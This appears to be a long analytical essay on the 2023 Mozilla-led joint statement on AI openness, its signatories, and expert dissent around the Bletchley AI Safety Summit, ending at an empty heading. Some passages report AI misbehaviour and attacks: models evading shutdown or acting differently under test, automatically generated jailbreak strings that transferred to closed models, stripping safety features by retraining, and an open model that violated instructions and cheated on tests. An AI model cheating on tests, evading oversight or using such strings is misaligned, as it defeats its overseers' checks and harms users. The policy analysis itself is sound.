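# The 2023 Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness and Scientific Dissent at the Bletchley Park Summit

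## The Bletchley summit and what it claimed about expert opinion

The British government convened the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the countries present endorsed a common text, the Bletchley Declaration.

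The meeting also drew dissent. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, hosted a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, whose signatories argued that openness makes AI safer. During the same days, several prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng of Stanford, publicly attacked the warnings that AI could cause human extinction. How much this dissent hurt the summit depends on what the organisers had claimed about expert opinion, which was a good deal less than the phrase "shared consensus" in the government's Chair's Summary suggests.

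The UK Government's official introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the agenda mainly to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It focused on two dangers, which were misuse, such as someone getting a model's help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions. The organisers largely left misinformation, bias and job losses to other international bodies and national governments. A central part of the programme therefore concerned a risk whose very possibility was among the most disputed questions in the field, that people could lose control of AI.

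The summit's guest list represented a broader range of concerns than its agenda. The confirmed attendees on the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page included the Centre for AI Safety, which had organised the best-known extinction warning. They also included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which were better known for their work on harms that AI already causes.

### Closed, open-weight and open source models

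An AI model of the kind the summit discussed is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Open source AI also requires enough of the code, the weights and the information about training data for outsiders to use, study, change and share the system. In 2023 many people, including British officials, used "open source" loosely for models that were only open-weight. The distinction is blurry anyway because, as the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*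 explains, a developer can publish some code and withhold the weights, or publish the weights with little documentation and a restrictive licence.

The dispute over releasing weights was mostly about whether a developer can reverse a release. *Frontier AI*, the UK Government's discussion paper for the summit, explained that a company offering a model through an API can monitor its use and cut off access. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and others can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safety features, then use it in private where nobody is likely to notice. The paper also called open release essential for innovation and for wider research, including safety research. It acknowledged that keeping a model closed does not prevent others from using its outputs to build open models. Developers had trained Alpaca, an open model, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5,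 and Alpaca lacked GPT-3.5's safety features.

A concrete case came in February 2023, when Meta released a language model called LLaMA, ostensibly to approved researchers only. The full model appeared online within days, as the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) recounts. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), a Republican and a Democratic US senator, asked how Meta had assessed the risks before the release, and named spam, fraud, malware and harassment among the possible misuses. They wrote that open source models "will always be available to bad actors" once released, as quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*. Defenders of open development saw the letter itself as the danger. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, experts warned of its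 effect on open source AI as Congress turned to regulation.

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which describes drawbacks to both open and closed models. Its staff wrote that open models give malicious users more opportunities and increase the number of people a regulator must deal with, but also let a larger community look for biases and faults. A market of a few closed models offers fewer opportunities for misuse, but one undetected flaw could spread through everything built on those models, and their owners might gain too much influence over their own regulation.

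Most of the experts consulted did not expect open models to catch up with the leading laboratories. They still have not, but the gap is small. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI safety institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. In 2023 an official could still think of weight release as a problem mainly involving models behind the frontier, but that view is much harder to hold now.

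### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, explained the government's reasoning at the Royal Society in London six days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) started with the more tangible dangers: easier ways to make chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. He then raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

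For support, Sunak cited a one-sentence statement from five months earlier. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published it on 30 May 2023 with a list of signatories, who held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak read the sentence out and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts".

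The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* were eminent, but not all of them were AI experts. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement divides signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates, a US congressman and a professor of climate science. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

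The loose use of "experts" matters less than the limits of what a list of signatures can show. The Center's stated aim was to "create common knowledge of the growing number" of experts and public figures who took the most severe risks seriously, and the list does that well. It shows that many serious people were worried, but not how many of their colleagues had refused to sign or never heard of the statement, or how likely any signatory thought extinction was. In its press release, the Center went further and credited the signatories with "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, which signatures cannot do.

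Sunak did not go that far. Straight after the quotation, he said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at present, that there was "a real debate about this", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He then made his main argument, that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be so serious if they did occur that leaders had to act.

Sunak's second ground was that so many of the biggest developers were issuing warnings. Their warnings are a different sort of evidence from the opinion of scientists in general, because developers know their own systems best and also have money at stake. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, objected the same day in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that technology executives should not dominate the conversation because their conflicts of interest are too deep. Sunak's own officials had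 written in Annex A that many of the experts who predicted the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, had a commercial interest in it. They were discussing forecasts of capability, not extinction warnings, but the incentive is similar.

Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought this "overly bleak", given how much research on AI's social and ethical risks already existed. Instead of new laws, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme dangers, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework".

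The second, international part of his plan matters most for the question of consensus. Sunak said that "we don't have a shared understanding of the risks that we face", so he would push for a first international statement on the nature of those risks. He would also propose a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research. He described the IPCC as "set up to reach an international scientific consensus", the only time he used the word "consensus" in the speech.

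Governments took up the idea of a report, which became the International AI Safety Report (2026). It now has more than 100 expert authors and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, who had signed the May statement, chairs the report.

### How the government described the disagreement

The discussion paper and Annex A are dated 25 October, and the government released them with the speech the next day. In the accompanying announcement, the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), officials acknowledged "a range of views" among scientists and other experts, though they were blunter in the paper and annex.

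The discussion paper said that "many experts" thought loss of control very unlikely and that "many experts" thought it a real possibility that could prove permanent and catastrophic. The UK Government wrote that experts "significantly disagree" about the likelihood of a narrower scenario, in which AI systems actively work to reduce human control, and that those who thought it likely disagreed about when it would happen. Officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance in general within twenty years.

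These admissions were candid, but the paper was not a balanced review. Officials said at the outset that they were concentrating on the evidence for risks. A reader would learn that sceptics existed without learning much of their case. The footnotes are lopsided too. Officials cited one magazine article, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for the view that the danger is remote or a distraction. For the worried side they cited Hinton and Bengio, with their prizes and citation counts, and the May statement, with its "over 100 AI professors". The speech and the discussion paper therefore relied partly on the same list of names, which should be counted only once. Neither footnote gives the size of either camp.

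In Annex A, the Government Office for Science described a "loud and contentious debate" on existential risk that it thought unlikely to end soon. It concluded only that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a highly capable future system could pose an existential threat. The UK Government reported that many experts saw few plausible routes to such an outcome. A model would have to gain some control over something like weapons or financial systems, be able to manipulate them, and defeat the measures people took against it. The experts consulted gave dates for AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some answered "never".

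Officials found "no consensus" on when particular capabilities might emerge or how plausible they were. The one area of some agreement was which capabilities would be most worrying, including a system's ability to act autonomously, evade shutdown, improve itself, and behave differently under test than in use. A testing institute needs agreement on what to look for far more than agreement on whether such a system will ever exist.

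### Three claims that "consensus" can blur

A "consensus" on AI risk may mean that many experts are issuing warnings, that governments have agreed on a text, or that researchers broadly agree about what the evidence shows. None of these guarantees the others. Hundreds of scientists can sign a warning that thousands of their colleagues think is mistaken. Diplomats can agree on wording that each delegation interprets differently, whatever the state of the science. Researchers can also agree when governments do not, as the history of climate negotiations shows.

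Sunak said only that many experts were issuing warnings. The May statement was good evidence for this, although "leading AI experts" was too generous a label for some of the signatories.

Rishi Sunak hoped to secure agreement among governments at Bletchley, but on 26 October he could only promise to "push hard" for it. The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November, and the UK Government connected it with a "shared consensus" in the Chair's Summary. Whatever that phrase covers, the parties to the Declaration were states.

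Sunak did not claim expert consensus, in the sense of broad agreement among qualified researchers about the evidence. He said the opposite twice, once when he conceded that there was a debate and again when he denied that a shared understanding existed. He cited the IPCC, the climate panel, as a model for an institution that might in time produce scientific agreement on AI. He did not mean that AI science had already reached the level of agreement found in climate science.

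### Why the argument for precaution needs credible concern

Sunak could admit that experts disagreed and still argue for acting, because his argument weighs the size of a harm against its probability. The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows how little expert agreement that argument requires.

Suppose that losing control of AI would do £10 trillion of damage. A programme of testing and research costs £1 billion and would cut the probability of that disaster by a tenth. The programme is worth its price if

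probability × 1/10 × £10 trillion > £1 billion,

which means if the probability of disaster is above 0.1%.

Now suppose 100 experts disagree sharply, with 80 putting the probability at zero and 20 putting it at 5%. A minister who weights them equally gets an average of 1%, so the expected harm is 1% of £10 trillion, or £100 billion. The programme removes a tenth of that, £10 billion, and costs £1 billion. It therefore returns ten times its cost even though four in five experts think the danger is imaginary.

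The minister could give the worried twenty much less weight and still reach the same decision. The programme would break even if their combined weight fell from 20% to 2%, and below 2% the case for it would fail. The concern therefore has to be credible. A warning from people with no relevant knowledge, or with an overwhelming motive to exaggerate, might deserve less than 2%.

Some of the Oxford academics who responded to the speech attacked the argument on this point. Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, called existential fears misplaced because AI was several stages of development away from being so powerful. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that extrapolation often gives results no better than random, and so doubted that much could come of thinking about long-term risks without supporting data. If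 he is right, the 5% in the example is a guess presented as an estimate. This objection is serious, especially when the harm is extinction, because a large enough figure for that harm can justify almost any expense, however flimsy the probability.

But a lack of data does not make the probability zero, and much of what Sunak proposed was a way to get data. Tarassenko himself wanted researchers working under an AI equivalent of the IPCC to study the dangerous behaviour of robotaxis in San Francisco, hoping that lessons from short-term risks would apply to longer-term ones.

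The argument is much weaker as support for expensive measures. If the cost rises from £1 billion to £20 billion, perhaps because the measure stops people from releasing models that others would have put to good use, the probability has to exceed 2% to justify it. The average of 1% is then too low, although each of the twenty worried experts would still favour the measure. The experts' disagreement made no difference to the case for the cheap programme, but here the minister has to find out which of them are right.

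Sunak was mostly asking for modest measures: an institute, a report and an international statement. Restrictions on open release would be a greater burden, and the signatories of the joint statement disputed their benefit as well. If openness makes AI safer, as they held, then restricting it could raise the probability of disaster, and the "one tenth" in the calculation would be negative.

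## What the joint statement says and who signed it

Mozilla and Columbia University released the joint statement a day or two before the summit opened. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a Mozilla blog post of Tuesday 7 November, Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman and a co-author wrote that they had signed the letter "last week". Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) date it to October in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. If both accounts are right, it appeared on Monday 30 or Tuesday 31 October, so its drafters could not have been responding to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments published on 1 November.

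*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the joint statement as an open letter coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia, and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics gives the same account. Camille François of Columbia is the first signatory listed, and Surman is the second.

Most signatories joined within about a week. Dupple (2023), a technology newsletter, reported on 2 November that over 70 professionals had signed, which may just be a rounding of the 82 names that now head Mozilla's page. On 7 November, Surman and the co-author counted more than 1,500 signatories besides themselves, over four-fifths of the 1,821 the page now shows. Hardly anyone has joined since May 2024, when Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) put the number above 1,800.

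François and colleagues call these people "leading experts and community members" but don't give the proportion of each. The total is a fair measure of how much support the letter attracted, but the 82 named signatories are a better guide to how many experts agreed with it.

### The argument of the text

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is fewer than 400 words long. It begins by calling for people to "embrace openness, transparency, and broad access" to reduce AI's current and future harms, and says this should be "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's statement in May had used the same phrase about the risk of extinction. If the repetition was deliberate, the Mozilla signatories were arguing that openness deserved the same priority the May signatories had sought for extinction risk.

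The signatories then concede that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They reply that "the same holds true for proprietary technologies". This is surely correct, but nobody in the British government was claiming that closed models were harmless. Officials had pointed out that a developer cannot take back published weights, a difference the signatories do not mention. To answer it, they would have to estimate the marginal risk of open release, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. A week later Surman and the co-author made a stronger claim, that proprietary technologies were "just as likely to be abused". They appealed to the history of the internet but gave no figures.

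The statement's main claim is that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The reasoning comes from software security. If more people can inspect a system, more of them will find its faults, and someone can then fix them. But public access and scrutiny can each exist without the other. A government laboratory can examine a closed model under an agreement with its developer, and thousands of people can download an open model without any of them examining it. If scrutiny is what makes technology safer, the argument supports independent audits as much as it supports publishing weights.

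The signatories also reject the idea that "tight and proprietary control" of foundational models is "the only path" to protection from "society-scale harm", calling it naive at best and dangerous at worst. The word "only" narrows the view they reject. Someone who believes that a few of the most dangerous models should stay closed and most others should be open does not hold it. The British government did not hold it either, since its discussion paper had called open release essential for innovation and safety research.

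The statement then warns that "quickly rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. The force of this warning depends on which kind of regulation is wrong, but the statement gives no example. Surman gave one in written evidence to US senators on 8 November: a restrictive licensing regime, under which a company would need permission to develop AI (Surman 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). He thought this would favour a few dominant firms, which could afford to comply more easily than start-ups and open source developers. But he also told the senators that regulation was necessary and that open source developers should not be exempt from binding rules.

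The signatories then make the letter's boldest claim, that openness and transparency are "essential ingredients" if the objectives are safety, security and accountability. Read strictly, this means AI cannot be safe unless it is open. How bold the claim is depends on what "open" means, and the signatories acknowledge in the next paragraph that people are still debating this. They ask that the debate speed up work on openness instead of delaying it.

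The statement's use of "openness" is very ambiguous. "Openness is essential to safety" could mean that developers must publish weights, or that they must publish their test results, which OpenAI or Anthropic might accept. When Basdevant and colleagues tried to describe openness in AI a few months later, they divided a model into datasets, code and weights, and each of those into smaller parts. A developer can release each part more or less openly, with more or less documentation and under different licences. Eight of the paper's sixteen authors, including LeCun and Surman, are among the statement's 82 named signatories, yet the group chose not to list what a developer must release for a system to count as open.

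The signatories want investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", in support of three aims:

1. a faster understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms, through independent research, collaboration and shared knowledge;
2. more public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems;
3. lower barriers to entry for new companies and groups that want to build responsible AI.

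Independent research is the most closely tied to open weights. Some research on how a model works internally is impossible without them, although a developer could give selected researchers private access. Regulators do not need a public release, because a government can require a company to give its inspectors access. Lower barriers to entry mainly benefit competition. They improve safety only if the new developers are responsible, or if a market with many developers is safer than one with few. Many people who worried about misuse believed a market with few developers was safer.

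The letter ends by saying that "openness is an antidote, not a poison". People remember this line, and François and colleagues and the Institute of Global Politics quote it when they describe what the signatories declared. It is much stronger than the paragraphs before it, in which openness has risks and is one ingredient among others. On 7 November, Surman and a co-author wrote more modestly that openness in software and in science was "neither a silver bullet nor a danger".

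### What a signature commits a person to

The signatories write that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". They do not propose a rule for releasing models, such as a capability level above which developers should withhold the weights, or an unrestricted right to publish weights. The joint statement does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The nearest equivalent is "society-scale harm", and the signatories do not estimate how likely such harm is. They also do not name the summit, the British government or frontier AI.

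Signatories could disagree about a specific law without contradicting the statement. For example, a law might let developers publish the weights of any model unless independent tests show that it would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. One signatory could support this law because it leaves nearly every model free for release, relies on outside scrutiny, and does not treat proprietary control as the only protection. Another could oppose it because the tests would be unreliable or large companies would influence them.

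In practice, opinions varied about this widely. In May 2024 Mozilla described a community in which some people wanted staged release, where a developer gives a few users access first, then widens access as it learns about the risks. Others cared more about openness in parts of the system besides the model, and others wanted every part to be as open as possible. Signatories differed in emphasis on regulation. Surman asked for binding rules that also cover open source, while Andrew Ng later wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that governments should not pass regulations that stifle open source development.

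Nobody could honestly sign the statement while believing that a handful of companies should develop all advanced models behind closed doors because any other arrangement would be too dangerous. A signatory also has to think that openness, in some sense, helps with safety on balance. Some serious researchers disagreed with that in 2023. Basdevant and colleagues cite a September 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI as an example of the case for restricting access to open models.

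But the joint statement does not address how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A researcher who put the probability at zero could sign it, and so could one who put it at 10% and thought outside scrutiny was the best way to lower it. The same person could sign both the May statement and the joint statement without contradiction, so it would be a mistake to treat the 1,821 signatures on the joint statement and the hundreds on the May statement as opposing votes on the same question.

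### The 82 named signatories

The signatories describe themselves as "scientists, policymakers, engineers, activists, entrepreneurs, educators and journalists", and the list matches that description. The table groups the 82 signatories by the affiliation each gave. The right-hand column shows how many in each row research machine learning, the technique behind current AI, including people who study how such systems fail.

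| Affiliation given | Signatories | Machine-learning researchers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 18 | 8 |
| Civil society and open source organisations, including think tanks | 15 | 1 |
| Other companies and consultancies | 15 | 2 |
| Mozilla | 8 | 1 |
| Companies that release or host open models (Mistral, Meta, Hugging Face) | 7 | 4 |
| Non-profit groups that build open models or datasets (EleutherAI, LAION, Allen Institute for AI) | 5 | 3 |
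| Investment firms | 4 | 1 |
| News and other media | 3 | 0 |
| Serving ministers | 2 | 0 |
| Former officials and politicians | 2 | 0 |
| None given | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **82** | **21** |

About a quarter of the named signatories (21) are therefore machine-learning researchers, though several borderline cases could move the figure by a few either way. The count drops to 17 if it excludes Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Joy Buolamwini and Arvind Narayanan, who mainly study how AI systems behave in use and whom they harm. The ten other academics, including the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, work on subjects such as security, public policy and innovation.

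This mix of signatories suits a letter about governance, because lawyers, journalists and economists know things about monopoly and accountability that machine-learning researchers may not. The list is less useful as evidence of what AI researchers think. It shows that some very eminent ones believed openness would make AI safer but, like the May statement, it doesn't show how many others declined to sign.

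The eight people from Mozilla are Surman, Mitchell Baker, J. Bob Alotta, Imo Udom, Ayah Bdeir, Saoud Khalifah, Mohamed Nanabhay of Mozilla Ventures, and Birhane, who signed as a Mozilla Fellow. The true number may be ten, because Mozilla's 2024 post lists Raji, who signed under UC Berkeley, as a Mozilla fellow, and Victor Storchan, who gave no affiliation, as the head of research at Mozilla.ai, the foundation's AI company. Raffi Krikorian and Nabiha Syed are now senior figures at Mozilla, according to SMEStreet's *Mozilla Highlights Open Source AI at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, but this count excludes them because they signed under other affiliations in 2023.

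Of the 82 signatories, 20 worked for organisations with a direct stake in open AI. Eight of them were from Mozilla. The other twelve worked for organisations that built or distributed open models or the data for them: five at non-profit groups, three at Mistral, two at Meta and two at Hugging Face. Mistral, a French start-up, had just released its first open-weight model, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. The investors who signed may also have had a stake, depending on their investments.

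None of the 82 signatories listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft as an affiliation. The May statement was nearly the reverse, with leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but none from Meta. Each statement drew support from the companies whose products it favoured. This is a reason to give less weight to the signatures of those companies' staff on both lists, but not to ignore them, because people often join a company that already shares their views. It doesn't apply to the signatures of Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, or Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

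### Meta's researchers and the critics of present harms

News reports led with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, but the other signatories did not necessarily share his opinion of extinction warnings. In the same days, LeCun was criticising Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers to have issued such warnings. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports his argument that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of the industry. Andrew Ng, another signatory, was also attacking the warnings. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, signed too, but her signature alone is not evidence that she agreed with LeCun and Ng about extinction.

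Raji, Buolamwini and Birhane came to the letter from a different background. Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on women with darker skin, and Raji had worked on audits of such systems. Birhane had documented racist and misogynistic material in the large image collections that developers use for training. All three had needed access to a system or its data to find the harm, and companies had not always welcomed the results. For researchers in this position, openness is a way to hold companies, including Meta, to account.

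The difference became public within weeks. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, had signed the same letter as LeCun. Three weeks later, on 20 November, AI Now's managing director, Sarah West, discussed LeCun's testimony to the US Senate on a podcast from the Distributed AI Research Institute. LeCun had argued that a shared open model could become an industry standard. West said this would put a profit-making company in a very powerful position, because other developers would be building things that worked with Meta's system. Another guest, the linguist Andreas Liesenfeld, had helped conduct a survey of openness and said that Meta's LLaMA 2 had come almost at the bottom.

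Surman evidently saw the problem too, warning senators in the evidence that many actors were using "narratives of openness as a facade" to advance their own interests. Surman suggested that regulators treat a small non-profit group differently from a large technology company, and named no company, but Meta is an obvious candidate. Members of the coalition disagreed about whether Meta was one of the few companies that they all thought should not control AI.

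The number of signatories does not show how many people reject extinction warnings. Some signatories thought the warnings were scientifically wrong. Others were more concerned that the warnings drew attention away from people AI was already harming. That is a claim about priorities, and it could be correct even if the risk of extinction is real. Other signatories may have had no firm opinion about the warnings.

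### Signatories at Bletchley

Many of the signatories' organisations had seats at the summit. The UK Government published a list of attending organisations and governments that names no individuals, so only a rough comparison is possible. Fourteen of the organisations on it also appear among the signatories' affiliations:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Columbia, UC Berkeley, Stanford, Harvard's Berkman Center, the Institute for Advanced Study and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.
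- **Civil society:** Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology.
- **Model developers and hosts:** EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral.

Counting France's digital minister and everyone from Mozilla and Harvard, 30 of the 82 signatories belonged to a body on the government's list. They did not necessarily all attend the summit. Berkeley, for example, could have sent any of its many AI researchers, some of whom held views very different from Raji's.

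At least two signatories attended the summit. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the roundtable on the risks of integrating frontier AI into society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises that discussion in points that officials had reviewed with her. According to the summary, frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights", among other things, and governments should make better use of existing rules on matters such as privacy and liability. "Existential threat" does not refer to extinction here. After signing the joint statement, Schaake had therefore helped to shape the part of the summit's record that covered the subject critics accused the summit of neglecting.

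Kak took part on both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak told government leaders and company executives that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors". The joint statement raised the same concern about concentrated power.

Meta and Mistral, whose staff had signed a letter in praise of openness, also joined a smaller session on 2 November about safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the companies and governments present agreed on the need to assess the risks of new models rigorously "before and after they are deployed". Both companies therefore accepted, at least on paper, the need for testing before release. For developers of open-weight models, this matters more than testing afterwards because they cannot undo a release.

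France took part in the same session. Jean-Noël Barrot signed the joint statement as France's serving minister for digital affairs. Six other signatories came from French organisations, three from Mistral and one each from INRIA, the École normale supérieure and Université Paris 8. A day or two later, France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Computer Weekly, Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, told reporters at Bletchley that the meeting was "timely, useful" and a very positive achievement for Sunak.

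Barrot had endorsed the value of openness and France had endorsed a text about the risks of advanced AI. A government can consistently hold both positions. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that France resisted the British and American framing once it began to influence policy. France nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful AI systems, and it promoted a vision of openness and innovation that seemed at least partly designed to oppose the emphasis on security. Barrot's signature was an early sign that a government could endorse the Declaration and still disagree with the summit's hosts about what to do next.

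The other serving minister on the list was Audrey Tang of Taiwan, which does not appear among the attending governments.

### How far "counter-statement" fits

The letter's timing suggests that it was a counter-statement, and so does what the organisers wrote afterwards. On 7 November, Surman and his co-author complained that the dominant ideas at the summit had been "less encouraging" than President Biden's 30 October executive order on AI. They objected to the attention given to corporate self-regulation and to hints of licensing. They also saw a "major threat" in people who used the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open source AI. Mozilla recalled in a February 2025 post, *Paris AI Action Summit*, that open source AI "was framed as a risk" at Bletchley, and linked those words to the letter.

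However, the signatories put their names to the letter, not to Mozilla's blog. On 1 November, a group of civil society organisations and experts attending the summit signed a separate communique that opposed it outright. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduces this text as a call for regulation of well-established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models". Its signatories named the summit and said what they wanted governments to do differently, but people could sign the joint statement without doing either.

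It is also unclear exactly whom the signatories were arguing against. A Politico briefing of 3 November, which OpenUK (2023) republished, divides the debate into two camps, with OpenAI, Anthropic and people worried about existential risk favouring closed models, and EleutherAI, Stability AI and Meta favouring open ones. The British government did not clearly belong to the first camp. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Politico that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", a position most of the signatories would have welcomed.

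"Counter-statement" is therefore a fair name for Mozilla's aim, which was to stop a meeting about extreme risks from becoming an argument for closed models. It describes the text poorly and the signatories even less well, since some of them were helping to run the meeting. Sunak had said that there was no shared understanding of the risks, but Surman and the co-author wrote that there was "near consensus" that AI presents risks and harms, from discrimination today to longer-term dangers that researchers were still exploring. They did not mean that experts agreed about extinction. In their view, experts disagreed about what regulation should look like.

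## Whether open models make AI safer

The joint statement's central claim is that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. That claim is partly factual, and three years of releases have produced some evidence about it. The signatories said openness would help by enabling independent research, increasing public scrutiny and allowing new developers to enter the field. Each of these requires a developer to release something different and someone else to make good use of it.

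### Independent research

Access to a model's weights matters most for research. People who can only use a model through an API can ask it questions and study the answers. With the weights, they can also see what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, change some of the numbers inside it, and observe how its behaviour changes. Much of interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, works this way.

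Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call access to model weights essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety. They also note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, and that these models' safety measures can make some research impossible. For example, one study simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Nine of the paper's 25 authors are among the joint statement's 82 named signatories, so the paper is probably the closest thing to a full argument for the statement, though its claims are much more cautious.

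The British government's own testers work at the institute that Sunak announced, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists safety research among the benefits of open weights, and says that some of the Model Transparency team's work at the institute depends on access to them.

A 2023 discovery shows that such research is valuable but hard to call a gain for safety. Using two open models, researchers found a way to automatically generate strings of characters that made a model obey requests it should have refused. The strings also worked on the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, count this among the dangers of open release, because publishing one model exposed the weaknesses of others. But those weaknesses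 already existed, and the companies could now work on them. Whether the public ended up safer depends on whether the companies addressed the weaknesses before others exploited them.

Researchers need a model's training data as well as its weights to answer some important questions. To find out whether a model's bias comes from its training data, they have to compare the two. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a good test score means little if the answers were in the training data. Yet developers seldom publish the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

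*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several exceptions that publish data and code as well as weights, including EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, both of which had staff among the signatories. A public consortium in Switzerland has also released all three. Lambert classes Kimi, the Chinese model family that led the open-weight field in late 2026, as weights-only.

As alternatives to public release, Seger and colleagues suggest private downloads for selected outsiders, or a special API with deeper access. They say someone independent should choose these outsiders, because a company that picks its own examiners can leave out those likely to cause it trouble. The best argument for releasing weights to everyone is that this arrangement, though well suited to planned audits, would do less for a doctoral student with an unusual idea whom no committee would have picked.

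### Public scrutiny

Scrutiny by journalists, auditors and regulators depends at least as much on documentation as on weights. Outsiders with the weights can test a model for bias or dangerous abilities, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which the main open developers tended to be more transparent than closed ones. But they also stress that weights only make such tests possible. Outsiders can't learn from the weights where the data came from, how the developer treated the workers who labelled it, or how the model affects people once companies use it.

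The signatories also wanted to help regulators monitor large AI systems. Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to examine, but it also makes its use harder to track. A regulator could demand a company's records of its API customers, whereas the developer of a downloaded model has no records of its users by default.

The reception of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how well the first half of the mechanism can work. In under three months, several organisations with no stake in praising the model had examined it and published their findings. A US government centre published an assessment of its hacking abilities on 17 September, and Anthropic published another on 29 September. A month later the security firm Irregular reported that the model could carry out attacks in several stages and, in separate tests, violated its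 instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results.

However, none of them could do much about it. Z.ai can improve the next version, but it can't change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Testing a model's behaviour also doesn't always require its weights, and AISI runs the same hacking tests on closed models. The case therefore supports the signatories' claim that openness exposes faults, but not the further claim that exposure makes the technology safer, because somebody also has to repair the faults.

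### New developers

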